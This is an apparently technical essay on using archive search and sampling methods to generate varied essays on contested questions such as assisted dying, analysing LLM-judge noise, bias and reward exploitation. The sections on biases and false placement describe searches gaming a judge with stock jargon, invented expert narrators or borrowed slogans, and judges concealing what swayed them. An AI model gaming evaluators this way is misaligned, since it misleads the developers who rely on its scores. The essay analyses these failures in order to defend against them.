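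Three problems can cause this. *Lucky scores* come from randomness, as when a judge gives an essay 7 on one call and 9 on the next, and the archive records the 9. *Shared bias* occurs when the judge consistently overrates some feature, such as a confident opening, in every cell. *False placement* occurs when an essay enters a cell by naming a value or repeating a slogan without arguing from it. An essay might open with "every life is sacred" and then discuss only what hospices cost.

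### Lucky scores

Suppose the judge's score is s = q + ε, where q is the essay's real quality and ε is a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If n equally good essays compete for a cell, the one with the largest error wins. On average, the judge overrates it by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n)\big]$$

When scoring errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the largest overestimate is on average about 1.5 points among 10 essays and 2.2 among 50. So if 50 essays all deserve a 6, the one kept as the elite will have a score of about 8.2. If real quality also has a standard deviation of one point, scoring error accounts for half of the winner's lead over the average essay, or about 1.1 points for 10 essays and 1.6 for 50.

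An inflated score makes an elite hard to replace, even with a better essay. A new essay that deserves a 7 has only about a 12% chance of beating an elite that deserves a 6 but scored 8.2. Inflation also favours the cells that receive the most essays. If real quality is equal, a cell that has had 50 attempts will score about 0.7 points higher than one that has had 10, so the views a model writes most readily will seem the best argued. Raising the number of attempts from 10 to 50 in all 24 cells would add about 17 points to the QD score even if the essays were no better.

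Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, measured this effect on four simulated robot tasks with random variation in the results. They retested each stored solution 512 times and used the median results to fill an empty grid, the corrected archive. Of the methods they compared, MAP-Elites overestimated its QD score the most. Even a version that generated random solutions instead of mutating old ones gave more accurate scores on three of the four tasks. They attribute the overestimate to MAP-Elites testing slight variations of good solutions until one scores well by luck.

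A search that rewrites essays can exploit a judge's errors even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose a judge always gives the same text the same score, but rewording a sentence can move that score by a point. Fifty light rewrites then give the search fifty chances to get a score that is too high. Scoring the winner again won't reveal the error, because the judge will give it the same score. The developer would have to score several paraphrases of the winner and average the results.

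Random variation between repeated calls to the scoring model may, on its own, inflate scores only modestly. In the poetry task of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, GPT-4's ratings of the same poem differed by no more than one point out of ten, so a lucky call could score a poem less than a point above its average.

### Biases that selection amplifies

The same work has some of the best evidence of judges giving high scores to texts that people don't value. Bradley and colleagues found that the judge's quality scores generally rose with the annotators' ratings, but this link disappeared for texts scoring between 0.995 and 1. Such scores weren't rare, since the researchers had chosen score ranges that each contained a similar number of texts. They suspect that phrasings in some texts raised the judge's scores without impressing people.

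The narrow range of scores might also explain why they showed no link to human ratings, since small differences in score are hard to match with differences in ratings. But the judge's confidence can still grow a lot within that range. The log odds rise by 3.9 from 0.995 to 0.9999, as much as from 0.5 to 0.98. A search that maximises this confidence could therefore keep replacing elites long after readers stopped seeing any benefit.

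A simpler scorer was easier to exploit. In one experiment on opinions, Bradley and colleagues replaced the judge with embeddings and scored each text by its similarity to the query "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The highest-scoring texts closely resembled the query. When the search used handwritten starting examples and the usual mutation method, people rated the texts selected by embeddings 1.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for those selected by the judge. The judge also did better in the three other set-ups they tried.

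The runs without handwritten examples are further evidence of this. Their human QD score was about half that of the runs with examples, but the judge's QD scores for the two versions were too close to tell apart. Good starting examples may therefore keep a search among texts that the judge can assess reliably. The mutation method also matters. When the search replaced only one example in the prompt at a time, the human score without handwritten examples rose from 0.383 to 0.540. On opinions it reached 0.833, higher than the 0.739 with handwritten examples. These figures come from only five texts per task.

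More recent studies have found cues that can sway a judge without improving the answer. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and Rohban (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of answers to everyday questions and pairs of creative texts, labelled as written by an expert, another person or a language model, or as old or recent. The labels influenced the verdicts, but the judges almost never mentioned them, instead justifying their choices by the content. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extended the test to more models and found larger shifts on creative writing than on factual answers.

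An essay can carry a similar label in its own text. If essays that begin "As a palliative care doctor for thirty years" tend to win, many elites will end up narrated by invented doctors. Reading the judge's explanations probably won't reveal the cause.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an exploit in a system that automatically improved another model's prompt. A judge rated the model's explanations and gave heavy weight to certain technical terms. The optimiser exploited this by changing the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those terms. The scores rose although the passage added no meaning. An essay search could raise its scores in the same way by filling introductions with "autonomy", "dignity" and "safeguards".

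### Getting into a cell without making its argument

Unlike an ordinary classification mistake, a false placement is favoured by selection. Arguing for assisted dying from the sanctity of life is hard, so a genuine attempt might be weak. A polished essay about autonomy with two added sentences on the sanctity of life can land in the same cell without making that argument. Suppose nine genuine essays with an average score of 6 reach the cell, along with one misplaced essay with an expected score of 8, and each score has a standard deviation of one point. The misplaced essay takes the cell about two times in three, even though the judge placed nine of the ten essays correctly.

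In the classic demonstration, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used MAP-Elites to generate images, with one cell for each of the 1,000 categories that an image classifier could recognise. An image's quality score for a category was the classifier's confidence that it belonged there. The researchers hoped to get recognisable pictures. After 5,000 rounds, the median confidence was 88%, but most of the pictures were patterns that people would not have identified.

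Many of the patterns contained features distinctive of their category. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only needed to produce features that set a category apart, not all the features of a typical example. Repeating a feature also often raised the model's confidence, which usually fell slightly when they removed the extra copies.

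In an essay, stock phrases could work like the red stitching. "Sacred", "God-given" and "playing God" distinguish sanctity-of-life arguments from others quite well, so a judge may rely on them even when the reasoning is about something else. A current language model will still write fluent essays, so they would look much more plausible than those images, and a hurried reader could miss the problem.

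The search can also exploit unstable classification. Flageat and Cully note that MAP-Elites favours solutions whose descriptors vary from one test to the next, because they can enter several cells. For example, if an essay on assisted dying mentions all four values equally, the judge might label it autonomy on one call and relief of suffering on another. Light rewrites of the same essay could then occupy both cells.

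### Why an archive makes this both worse and easier to see

An archive selects a winner in every cell. With 50 attempts in each of 24 cells, it could contain 24 essays that the judge overrates by 2.2 points each. If a search kept only the top-scoring essay from the same 1,200, the judge would overrate it by more, about 3.3 points, but a developer would have only one essay to check.

Reusing winning essays can then spread their flaws. If an essay wins its cell with an invented doctor, the model may copy the doctor into the next essay, which can win another cell for the same reason. Rare cells are especially vulnerable because the search keeps the first essay it finds for them and may find few others to compare with it. Directing more attempts at weak cells helps the search find essays that really fit them, but also gives it more chances to find one that only appears to fit.

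But the spread also makes the flaw visible. The same invented doctor in 15 of 24 elites, on both sides of the debate, suggests that the judge gives higher scores to essays that mention doctors, whereas in a single winning essay the doctor would look like a choice of style. A developer can look for phrases that become more common across the archive as scores rise. Nguyen and colleagues similarly suggest using their archive to show which features a classifier has learned. Comparing cells can't reveal a trick that works in only one of them, so this method is better at exposing shared biases than false placements.

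### Which defences work against which problem

| Defence | Lucky scores | Shared bias | False placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring elites | Yes | No | Only if the label wavers |
| Held-out judge | Yes, in the final scores | If it lacks the bias | If it reads the essay correctly |
| Several judges | Partly | If their errors differ | If their errors differ |
| Blind duels | Mostly | No | No |
| Length and format rules | No | Only for length and format | No |
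| Human audit | Yes, with several readers | Mostly | Yes |

Rescoring is the best-studied defence. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, reserved 25% of evaluations for solutions already in the archive. Their method removes some of them, tests them again, averages the new results with the old ones and puts each solution back wherever it now belongs. Each cell keeps up to eight candidates, so another can replace the elite if it moves or loses its place. The method matched or beat the best earlier method on every robot task in their main comparison. Guo and colleagues also built periodic rescoring into their system for generating text.

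Rescoring essays takes fairly little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything new. A quarter of 1,000 evaluations would allow about ten new scores for each of 24 elites, and averaging ten scores cuts a random error of one point to about 0.3. The average should exclude the score that won the essay its place, since that score is the most likely to be inflated by luck.

Scoring every new answer several times works less well. Flageat and Cully found that it produced less varied archives on two of their tasks, probably because it rejected unreliable early solutions that could have led to better ones. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) instead makes solutions more consistent after the search ends. Flageat and colleagues report that this method needs at least ten times as many evaluations as the others, but a developer could borrow the idea by rewriting an elite until the judge labels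 it the same way on every call.

Rescoring doesn't correct bias, because a judge that overrates doctors will overrate them every time. A *held-out judge*, which takes no part in the search and scores only the finished archive, can catch biases that it doesn't share. When Nguyen and colleagues showed their images to a classifier with a different design, it gave only 17% to 21% of them the same label as the original classifier, so it would have exposed about four in five. Language models from different companies may share more weaknesses than those classifiers did, so a held-out judge would probably catch a smaller share of bad essays. The held-out judge also stops being independent if the developer keeps adjusting the search until its scores improve.

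The same applies to human labels used to tune a judge's prompt. Wahi tuned one judge on 15 code directories until it matched 80% of the human labels, but it matched only 51.9% of the labels on the full set of 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a model calibrated on human labels had labelled those 39, so the drop doesn't measure disagreement with people alone. Even so, a developer should set aside some human-labelled essays for a final check.

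### Why more judges add so little

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggested using several judges in the hope that their blind spots would differ. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39 on the main dataset, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member at 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel.

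Stronger models do not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they judged which of two answers was better. The three models were right about 92% of the time on average, but together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 1/0.56, or about 1.8 independent judges.

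Weaker models made different mistakes, so adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than the three leading models alone on one dataset (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on a second, about safety (71.3% against 68.0%). Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure shared errors and choose a voting rule.

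These tests used ordinary answers, but a search looks for unusual ones that raise the panel's score. Nguyen and colleagues ran such a search on three image classifiers of different designs, using their average confidence as the score. After 4,000 rounds, the search had still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 categories. An average can also hide a low score from one judge if two others give high scores. For an essay archive, it may be safer to use the judges' lowest score and to accept a label only if they all agree, though this would probably exclude some unusual but legitimate essays.

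### Duels, penalties and human readers

In a blind duel, the judge compares the two texts afresh, so an old lucky score can't keep an elite in place. The final average in *QD-Rec* should therefore be less inflated than an average of the same scores that decided each contest. But the same GPT model gives the scores and judges the duels, so a phrase it overrates can help an entry in both.

A weaker essay can also win a duel by luck. If the judge picks the worse of two essays 20% of the time, an excellent elite has an 11% chance of surviving ten challenges from weaker essays. Asking the judge twice, with the essays in reverse order the second time, and replacing the elite only if the challenger wins both times would raise this to 66% if the two errors were independent. Comparing essays also doesn't guarantee that the judge attends to their content. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites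 research in which models that gave the same output to every question won surprisingly often on some automatic tests.

Length and format rules deal only with the features they name. A fixed length penalty can also be wrong, because longer answers are sometimes better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that preferred answers tended to be wordier in one dataset and less wordy in another. Keeping all essays to a similar length, as suggested earlier, avoids having to guess whether longer answers are better.

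Cao and colleagues also tested a more flexible correction. They had 21 judges compare answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail, then used reference labels to learn how much each attribute should count. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. With labels from people who had read essays on both sides, a developer could use this method to give less weight to confident or emotional language. The method wouldn't help when a judge misreads an attribute, for instance by mistaking a slogan for an argument.

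Training a judge to recognise known exploits had mixed results in the image experiments. When Nguyen and colleagues added fooling images to the training data as a separate category, the large classifier's median confidence in new ones fell from 88% to 12%. A smaller classifier of handwritten digits was as easy to fool as before, even after 15 rounds of retraining. The retrained large classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures in the fooling category, because they had come from the same kind of image generator. A judge trained on a model's bad essays could similarly learn to reject the model's usual style, and so reject its good essays too.

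To check for false placement, a developer could remove the sentences that name the value and ask the judge to classify the essay again. An essay that argues from the sanctity of life should keep its label without the word "sacred", while one that only borrows the vocabulary should lose it. Nguyen and colleagues similarly removed repeated features from their images, but nobody appears to have tested this approach on essays in an archive.

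Human readers can detect all three problems, although their ratings are noisy too. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, two annotators' ratings of the same text differed by 0.9 points on average on a five-point scale, and by two or three points in a fifth of cases. An audit should therefore use several readers per essay. Readers can share a judge's bias toward polished prose or an expert narrator, so they should check the argument as well as give an overall rating.

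A developer can audit the scores by showing readers each final elite beside an earlier elite from the same cell, with the scores hidden. If readers prefer the later essay in only about 25 of 50 pairs, the later gains in score probably didn't reflect better essays. The developer can then find the score above which readers stop noticing improvements and treat all higher scores as ties. Under the strict replacement rule, an elite that reaches this score stays in its cell, and the remaining budget can go to cells where the judge's scores still reflect what readers value.

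## Sampling methods that give varied answers without an archive

An archive search calls on a judge thousands of times, and each time the judge may favor a bad essay over a better one. A developer can avoid most of these judgments by asking a model for a batch of answers and selecting from it once, or not at all. These sampling methods also take far less compute, so an archive search is worth running only if it gives better results than they do.

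### Repeating the question

The simplest method is to send the same question many times. Each call is independent, so the model can't see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. If a model gives a religious case against assisted dying in 2% of its answers, the chance that 20 calls contain no such case is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With 100 calls, the chance is still about 13%.

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found this kind of repetition in leading models. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but in ten attempts the models gave only Euclid's. In 100 answers to a request to write about a famous physicist, they named about 6% of the people on the matching Wikipedia page. Explicitly asking for alternatives recovered some of the missing answers, but a substantial gap remained.

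Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, whether or not they are usable, and filters such as top-p can't separate the usable ones from the rest. Banayeeanzade and colleagues completed a text from each of many possible next tokens and had a judge check whether the result made sense. Any cutoff either dropped good continuations or let in bad ones. If a strict cutoff removes 10% of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of the good 20-step sequences can still appear.

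Temperature doesn't reliably vary the values in an answer either. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 on everyday requests and found that the range of values expressed didn't rise steadily with temperature. Developers also can't always change the setting. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to leave out the high-temperature methods for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, whose interfaces fix the temperature when the model reasons before answering.

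Sampling from several models may bring little or no improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 open models, each producing 50 answers per question. The score was the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total. On questions from real users, the best single model scored 23.8%, and splitting the 50 answers between the two best models raised this to 25.6%. On a second, hand-picked set of questions, the same split lowered the score from 47.0% to 45.6%.

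But the best model differed from question to question, and always choosing it would have raised the scores to 33.0% and 59.6%. Liu and colleagues trained a small program to predict the best model for each question, and it reached 26.3% on the first set, a modest gain given the work of running 18 models.

### Asking for several answers at once

When a model writes several answers in one reply, its context includes the earlier ones, so it can avoid repeating them. This is the simplest form of *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

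*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) gives the idea a precise form. The method draws a large pool of independent answers and then picks a small set from it at random, favouring sets whose members are good and dissimilar. For two answers with quality κ₁ and κ₂ and cosine similarity s, the probability of picking the pair is

$$P(\{1,2\}) \;\propto\; \kappa_1 \kappa_2\,(1 - s^2)$$

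Given equal quality, the method is about four times as likely to pick a pair of answers with similarity 0.5 as a pair with similarity 0.9. It improved the balance of quality and diversity on open-ended writing. But on contested questions, it can't pick an argument that the pool lacks, and it favours conventional answers because it bases quality on the model's own probability for the text.

Asking for a list avoids both drawbacks, and Zhang and colleagues tested it in their Community Alignment study. They first surveyed the preferences of 15,000 people, whom the polling company YouGov recruited in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose the best of four replies to each. Two replies represented opposite ends of a value dimension, one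 was balanced, and the fourth was an ordinary reply from Llama-3.3-70B.

The analysis used the two World Values Survey dimensions described earlier, here called traditional versus secular values and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. People within each country varied widely on both. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people had preferences within the models' range, and the other 59% leaned further towards traditional or survival values than any model did.

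The study then looked at sets of four answers, the most that people usually compare when developers collect preferences. When a model wrote the four independently, 15% of sets contained at least one traditional answer and 30% contained at least one survival answer, averaged across models. When the researchers instead asked for four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single reply, without naming any values, these shares rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

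By a rough calculation, if four independent answers include a traditional one 15% of the time, each answer has about a 4% chance of being traditional, and it would take about 23 of them to match the list prompt's 60%. For survival values, it would take about nine. The true numbers are probably higher, because a model may almost never give a traditional answer to some requests. Even with the list prompt, though, 40% of the sets had no traditional answer, so a developer who knows which values are missing should name them.

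Wider candidate sets also changed what models could learn. The researchers took opening messages from PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and other topics, and prepared three sets of candidate answers: independent answers from one Llama model, the original answers from 21 models, and lists of answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o picked the answer in each pair that better fitted a target value, such as tradition. The researchers then fine-tuned two Llama models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of the original Llama models.

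The fine-tuned models won about half of these comparisons with independent answers, no better than chance, and about 70% to 90% with lists. Lists from one model also worked much better than independent answers from 21 models, which is a strong argument against adding models to get variety.

The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this still allows a fair comparison between the candidate sets, but it doesn't show how large a change people would notice. The judge made a fair number of mistakes on ordinary answers, and a model trained on its choices could learn those mistakes and score well for repeating them. Most of the requests were also everyday ones, so the study doesn't show how well a list of four would cover the arguments about assisted dying.

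The team then used list prompts to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. For the first message of each conversation, three of the four answers came from one list and the fourth was an ordinary Llama reply.

### Asking for probabilities as well

*Verbalized sampling* adds one request to the list prompt. The model must state a probability beside each answer, as in "Generate five responses with their corresponding probabilities". Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, designed the method to offset what they call *typicality bias*, people's tendency to prefer familiar text. They model the reward that a rater gives to an answer y as

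$$r(x,y) \;=\; r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_base is its probability under the base model, and a positive α means that raters favour predictable text. If λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model, training on these rewards aims at

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\lambda}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}$$

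Suppose two essays are equally useful, but the base model writes one twice as often as the other. If γ is 5, the trained model writes the more typical essay 2⁵, or 32, times as often. Open questions have many equally useful answers, and among these the trained model favors the typical ones. This effect would occur even if raters were evenly split, so it adds to the suppression of minority views described at the start.

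To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Predictable answers may also be clearer, so the raters weren't necessarily wrong to prefer them, but the preference would reduce variety just as much either way.

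The prompt is supposed to work because the typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set, so a model that always gives its most typical reply will give varied answers. In the experiments on creative writing, every method produced 30 answers per prompt, and the list methods produced five per call. The table gives an automatic diversity score from 0 to 100, averaged over models, followed by people's ratings, from 1 to 4, of how different two answers were.

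| Task | One answer per call | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 / 1.90 | 18.3 / 2.07 | 21.9 / 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2 / 2.74 | 29.6 / 2.76 | 34.7 / 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0 / 1.83 | 58.8 / 2.93 | 62.5 / 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, people noticed a further gain when the model also stated probabilities. Larger models gained more than smaller ones.

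Geng and colleagues later tested newer models and found that plain lists often did better than the other existing methods they tried, including verbalized sampling. They tuned the number of answers per list and measured diversity only among answers that scored at least 95% of the average quality of ordinary replies. They suggest that earlier comparisons had not tuned the list length and had used too few answers to show how well lists can work.

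Asking for probabilities takes almost no extra effort, so a developer could try prompts with and without them. The prompt can also request only answers with a probability below, for example, 1%. In *Verbalized Sampling*, diversity rose as this limit fell, so a low limit might bring out rarely stated arguments about assisted dying. The stated probabilities don't measure public opinion, so a 0.05 beside a disabled activist's objection doesn't mean that 5% of people share it.

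### Asking for the values behind each stance

*Criteria-based prompting* elicits reasons more directly. In the version Hayati and colleagues tested, the model receives a statement and gives as many opinions on it as it can. Each opinion includes a stance, a few words naming the values or considerations behind it, and an explanation. For a statement supporting assisted dying, one opinion might begin "disagree; trust in doctors" and then argue that patients would fear their own physicians.

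Naming the criteria made the explanations more varied for most models, though the gain was small for the best one. On claims from a debating forum, the average distance between explanations rose from 0.237 to 0.283 for GPT-3.5 but only from 0.370 to 0.378 for GPT-4, and it fell slightly for Llama 3. The prompt included one worked example with ten opinions. Without an example, GPT-4's explanations were less varied when it had to name criteria (0.241) than when it did not (0.267). With five examples, the models tended to stick too closely to them.

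Hayati and colleagues then kept asking GPT-4 for more opinions, up to 20 per statement. On the forum claims, it typically produced seven distinct groups of criteria for each side, and never more than 17. These models are old, and current ones may produce more. The method is still useful because each answer is labelled with the value behind it, so a developer can easily see whether any answer mentions, for instance, the duties of doctors. Those labels could also suggest a values axis for an archive.

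### Where the lists run out

A model can list only a limited number of answers in one call. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) asked models to draw random numbers from given distributions. Lists of 10 or 35 numbers generally matched the distributions better than separate calls did, but a very small Llama model did worse with lists, and much worse with 35 numbers than with 10. The researchers stopped at 35 because models skipped items or cut longer lists short. The limit is probably lower for essays, which are far longer than numbers. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that quality declines when one call asks for too many answers, so its experiments used five.

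Sending the list prompt again brings back the original problem of repeated answers, because the model writes each new list without seeing the others. Ten lists of five essays on assisted dying may all begin with an essay about autonomy and end with one about the slippery slope.

Geng and colleagues address this by having a random number generator choose among the model's ideas. The model names several decisions that will shape the answer and lists options for the first. The generator picks one, and the model lists options for the next decision in light of that choice. For a question about assisted dying, the generator might pick opposition, then the viewpoint of a hospital chaplain, then an argument about what doctors owe their patients. On open-ended chat, with Claude Opus 4.8 and 256 answers per prompt, the method produced 7.1 times the diversity of ordinary sampling. It needed about 55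 answers to match 256 from list prompts.

However, the comparison is based on the number of answers, and the model plans in several steps before writing each one. A list prompt produces several answers in one call, so its disadvantage would be much smaller if both methods used the same amount of compute. The method also resembles an archive whose axes the model invents each time, except that it doesn't record which combinations have already appeared.

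*DIVERGE* (Hu, Tandon and Arora, 2026) does keep such a record. It has a model summarise the viewpoints in its earlier answers, identify a viewpoint they have neglected, search the web for evidence on it and write a new answer. In tests on open-ended user queries and on IssueBench, a set of prompts about political issues, it roughly doubled diversity compared with direct prompting and had little effect on quality as scored by a model judge. The prompt-based methods in the same tests gained little diversity and lost a good deal of quality.

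*DIVERGE* is the closest of these experiments to an archive search on contested questions. It suggests that a memory of past viewpoints helps even without cells or competition between answers. But *DIVERGE* also retrieves evidence and revises its drafts, so the memory may not account for all of the benefit. The researchers also did not compare *DIVERGE* with an archive.

A pool of answers can also be too varied if it is supposed to reflect a population. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures this by dividing the probability that two random model answers match by the same probability for human answers. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means *over-dispersion*, or too much variety. On survey questions, three of the four models tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before fine-tuning. On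 programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides.

An archive with equal numbers of essays for each stance would usually be over-dispersed by this measure. If 70% of people held one view, 20% another and 10% a third, two people chosen at random would agree with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. Two essays from an evenly divided archive would agree with probability one third, which is 0.62 times the probability for people. That is acceptable in a pool meant for comparing every view, but it would be misleading in a simulated opinion poll, as would a list of "diverse" answers.

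### What a fair comparison would require

No published study appears to have compared an archive with these sampling methods on contested questions with equal compute. The opinion-writing experiment in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* used an archive but didn't test list prompts, while the Community Alignment study and *DIVERGE* tested list-like methods without an archive. The closest test is the 2023 poetry task, where asking for each type of poem by name did about as well as the guided search.

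A comparison between archive search and sampling without an archive should give both the same number of model calls, including calls to judges. In *QD-Rec*, each evaluation takes three or four calls, so 1,000 evaluations take more than 3,000. With that many calls, a developer could instead generate about 270 lists of five essays, then use one call to classify and one to rate each of the 1,350 essays. The developer could then keep the best essay in each cell, as an archive does. Reporting tokens as well would be sensible, since a call that writes five essays uses more of them than a call that returns one label.

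The final scores should come from a judge that was not used in either method. The judge should also belong to a different model family from the writer, to avoid the family bias described earlier. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) recommends the same precaution.

Comparing the methods by their coverage of the archive's grid would favor the archive search, which is designed to fill that grid. A better measure, defined by Kirsten and colleagues, is the share of a reference set of valid answers that appears in the output. Before the experiment, researchers could list the arguments people have made about assisted dying and hide the list from both methods. If the list had 30 distinct arguments and a pool of essays contained 18 of them, the pool's viewpoint coverage would be 60%. Each method's pool should contain the same number of essays, since a larger pool tends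 to cover more.

People with different views should then rate the essays without knowing where they came from. This step is essential because in the 2023 experiments the judge rated the archive clearly ahead on opinions, but human raters did not. The test would also need dozens of questions, because a method that works well on assisted dying may do poorly on immigration.

### When an archive could be worth its cost

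At the top price for *QD-Rec*, $62 for 1,000 evaluations, archives for 10,000 questions would cost about $620,000. A list prompt takes one call per question. Even if each list cost as much as a full *QD-Rec* evaluation, about 6 cents, lists for all 10,000 questions would cost about $620. Ten differently worded list prompts per question would cost $6,200, or 1% of the price of the archives. Long essays would raise all of these figures, but archives would still cost far more.

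The extra computation for a quality-diversity search is easiest to justify for rare cells, which hold the kinds of answer a model seldom gives. A list of four or five answers will seldom include a religious argument for legalisation, and a direct request for one may return an essay about autonomy with a few pious phrases. Repeated attempts that start from related essays might eventually produce a real religious argument.

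The case for an archive is somewhat stronger when there are many axes, because 250 combinations of stance, value and tone are too many for one list and some will need several attempts. But a program can write 250 separate prompts as easily as 24, so the number of cells doesn't by itself require a search. An archive has an advantage over separate prompts only if essays in neighbouring cells help the model fill the difficult ones.

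A single list can't provide repeated improvement. Each essay in it is a first draft, whereas an elite in an archive has been judged better than other essays that competed for its place. This matters if quality is hard to achieve, as it may be when an essay has to satisfy people who hold the view it defends. If the judge can't recognise such quality, the extra rounds will mostly favour whatever the judge happens to like.

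An archive also shows the developer which cells of the grid are empty, which is hard to see from a folder of 50 sampled essays. But the developer can get the same information without a search by having the judge sort the sampled essays into the same grid. The only added cost is the judge's calls.

Developers can therefore reserve the expensive method for the questions that need it. A developer with 10,000 questions could send list prompts for all of them, sort the answers into grids and request the missing combinations by name. If important cells were still empty or weak for 200 questions, full archives for those would cost about $12,400.

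## Persona prompting compared with an archive

*Persona prompting* tells a model to answer as a described person, in the hope of getting a different view. It takes one call per answer and no judge, so it is another low-compute alternative to an archive.

The simplest persona is a label, such as an occupation or a list of demographic facts. A biography adds life history, habits and worries. Some prompts state the persona's politics or values, which is similar to the criteria-based prompting that Hayati and colleagues tested without personas. Developers who want many personas can draw them from an existing collection. PersonaHub has a billion short descriptions written by language models, and Nemotron Personas has 100,000 based on US population statistics. In a panel, several personas read one another's answers and discuss or debate them.

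### New views or new wording

Yao described the same 20 people at four levels of detail, from one sentence naming an occupation to a biography of about 150 words. With the biographies, the average distance between the opinions in the models' answers rose by 13.6% compared with no persona. In samples of equal size, the number of distinct kinds of opinion rose by 46%.

On most models, the occupation alone produced most of the gain in distance. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location reduced the spread of opinions on three of the seven models. Adding education, income, marital status, religion and politics after that made almost no difference. Human readers compared 42 matched pairs of answers and called the plain occupation's answer broader in 38% of judgements and the more detailed persona's in 29%, though a gap that small could be chance.

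Adding personas helped more than lengthening their descriptions. When Yao split the 20 personas at random into four groups, roughly three-quarters of the categories of opinion in each group appeared in no other group. Some of that difference is noise, since two random halves of the answers written without personas also differed on about 30% of their categories.

*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) found that personas mostly changed vocabulary. The researchers gave two large models 100 creative-writing prompts, with 100 personas from PersonaHub. For DeepSeek-V3, personas reduced repeated wording, but so did setting a word limit. A similarity score meant to capture meaning was 0.58 with or without a persona. Shortening "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy" to "a PR manager"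 also made no noticeable difference.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A creative-writing prompt often fixes the content, and Kambhatla and colleagues found that longer prompts left less room for the persona. Yao's study is the better guide for assisted dying because it used questions that call for opinions and removed style before measuring those opinions. But both studies rely on embeddings, which separate opposed positions poorly, so neither shows whether personas produce more essays on the less popular side.

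In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave four models 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, politics and personality. Each persona judged who was more to blame in 131 everyday conflicts, chosen because human raters were divided on them. With three of the four models, every group of personas blamed the narrator more than the other side on average, although the amount of blame varied with the persona. Politics and personality had the strongest effects.

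Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, used the same 131 conflicts with eight other models and 1,144 personas, and found that political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in ratings. With thousands of ratings, even an effect this small can be statistically significant. With one small Qwen model, all 1,144 personas gave the same rating on 17 of the conflicts. Xiao and colleagues didn't test GPT, Claude or Gemini, which may follow political descriptions better. Still, a developer who wants an essay against legalisation would do better to ask for one than to rely on a conservative persona.

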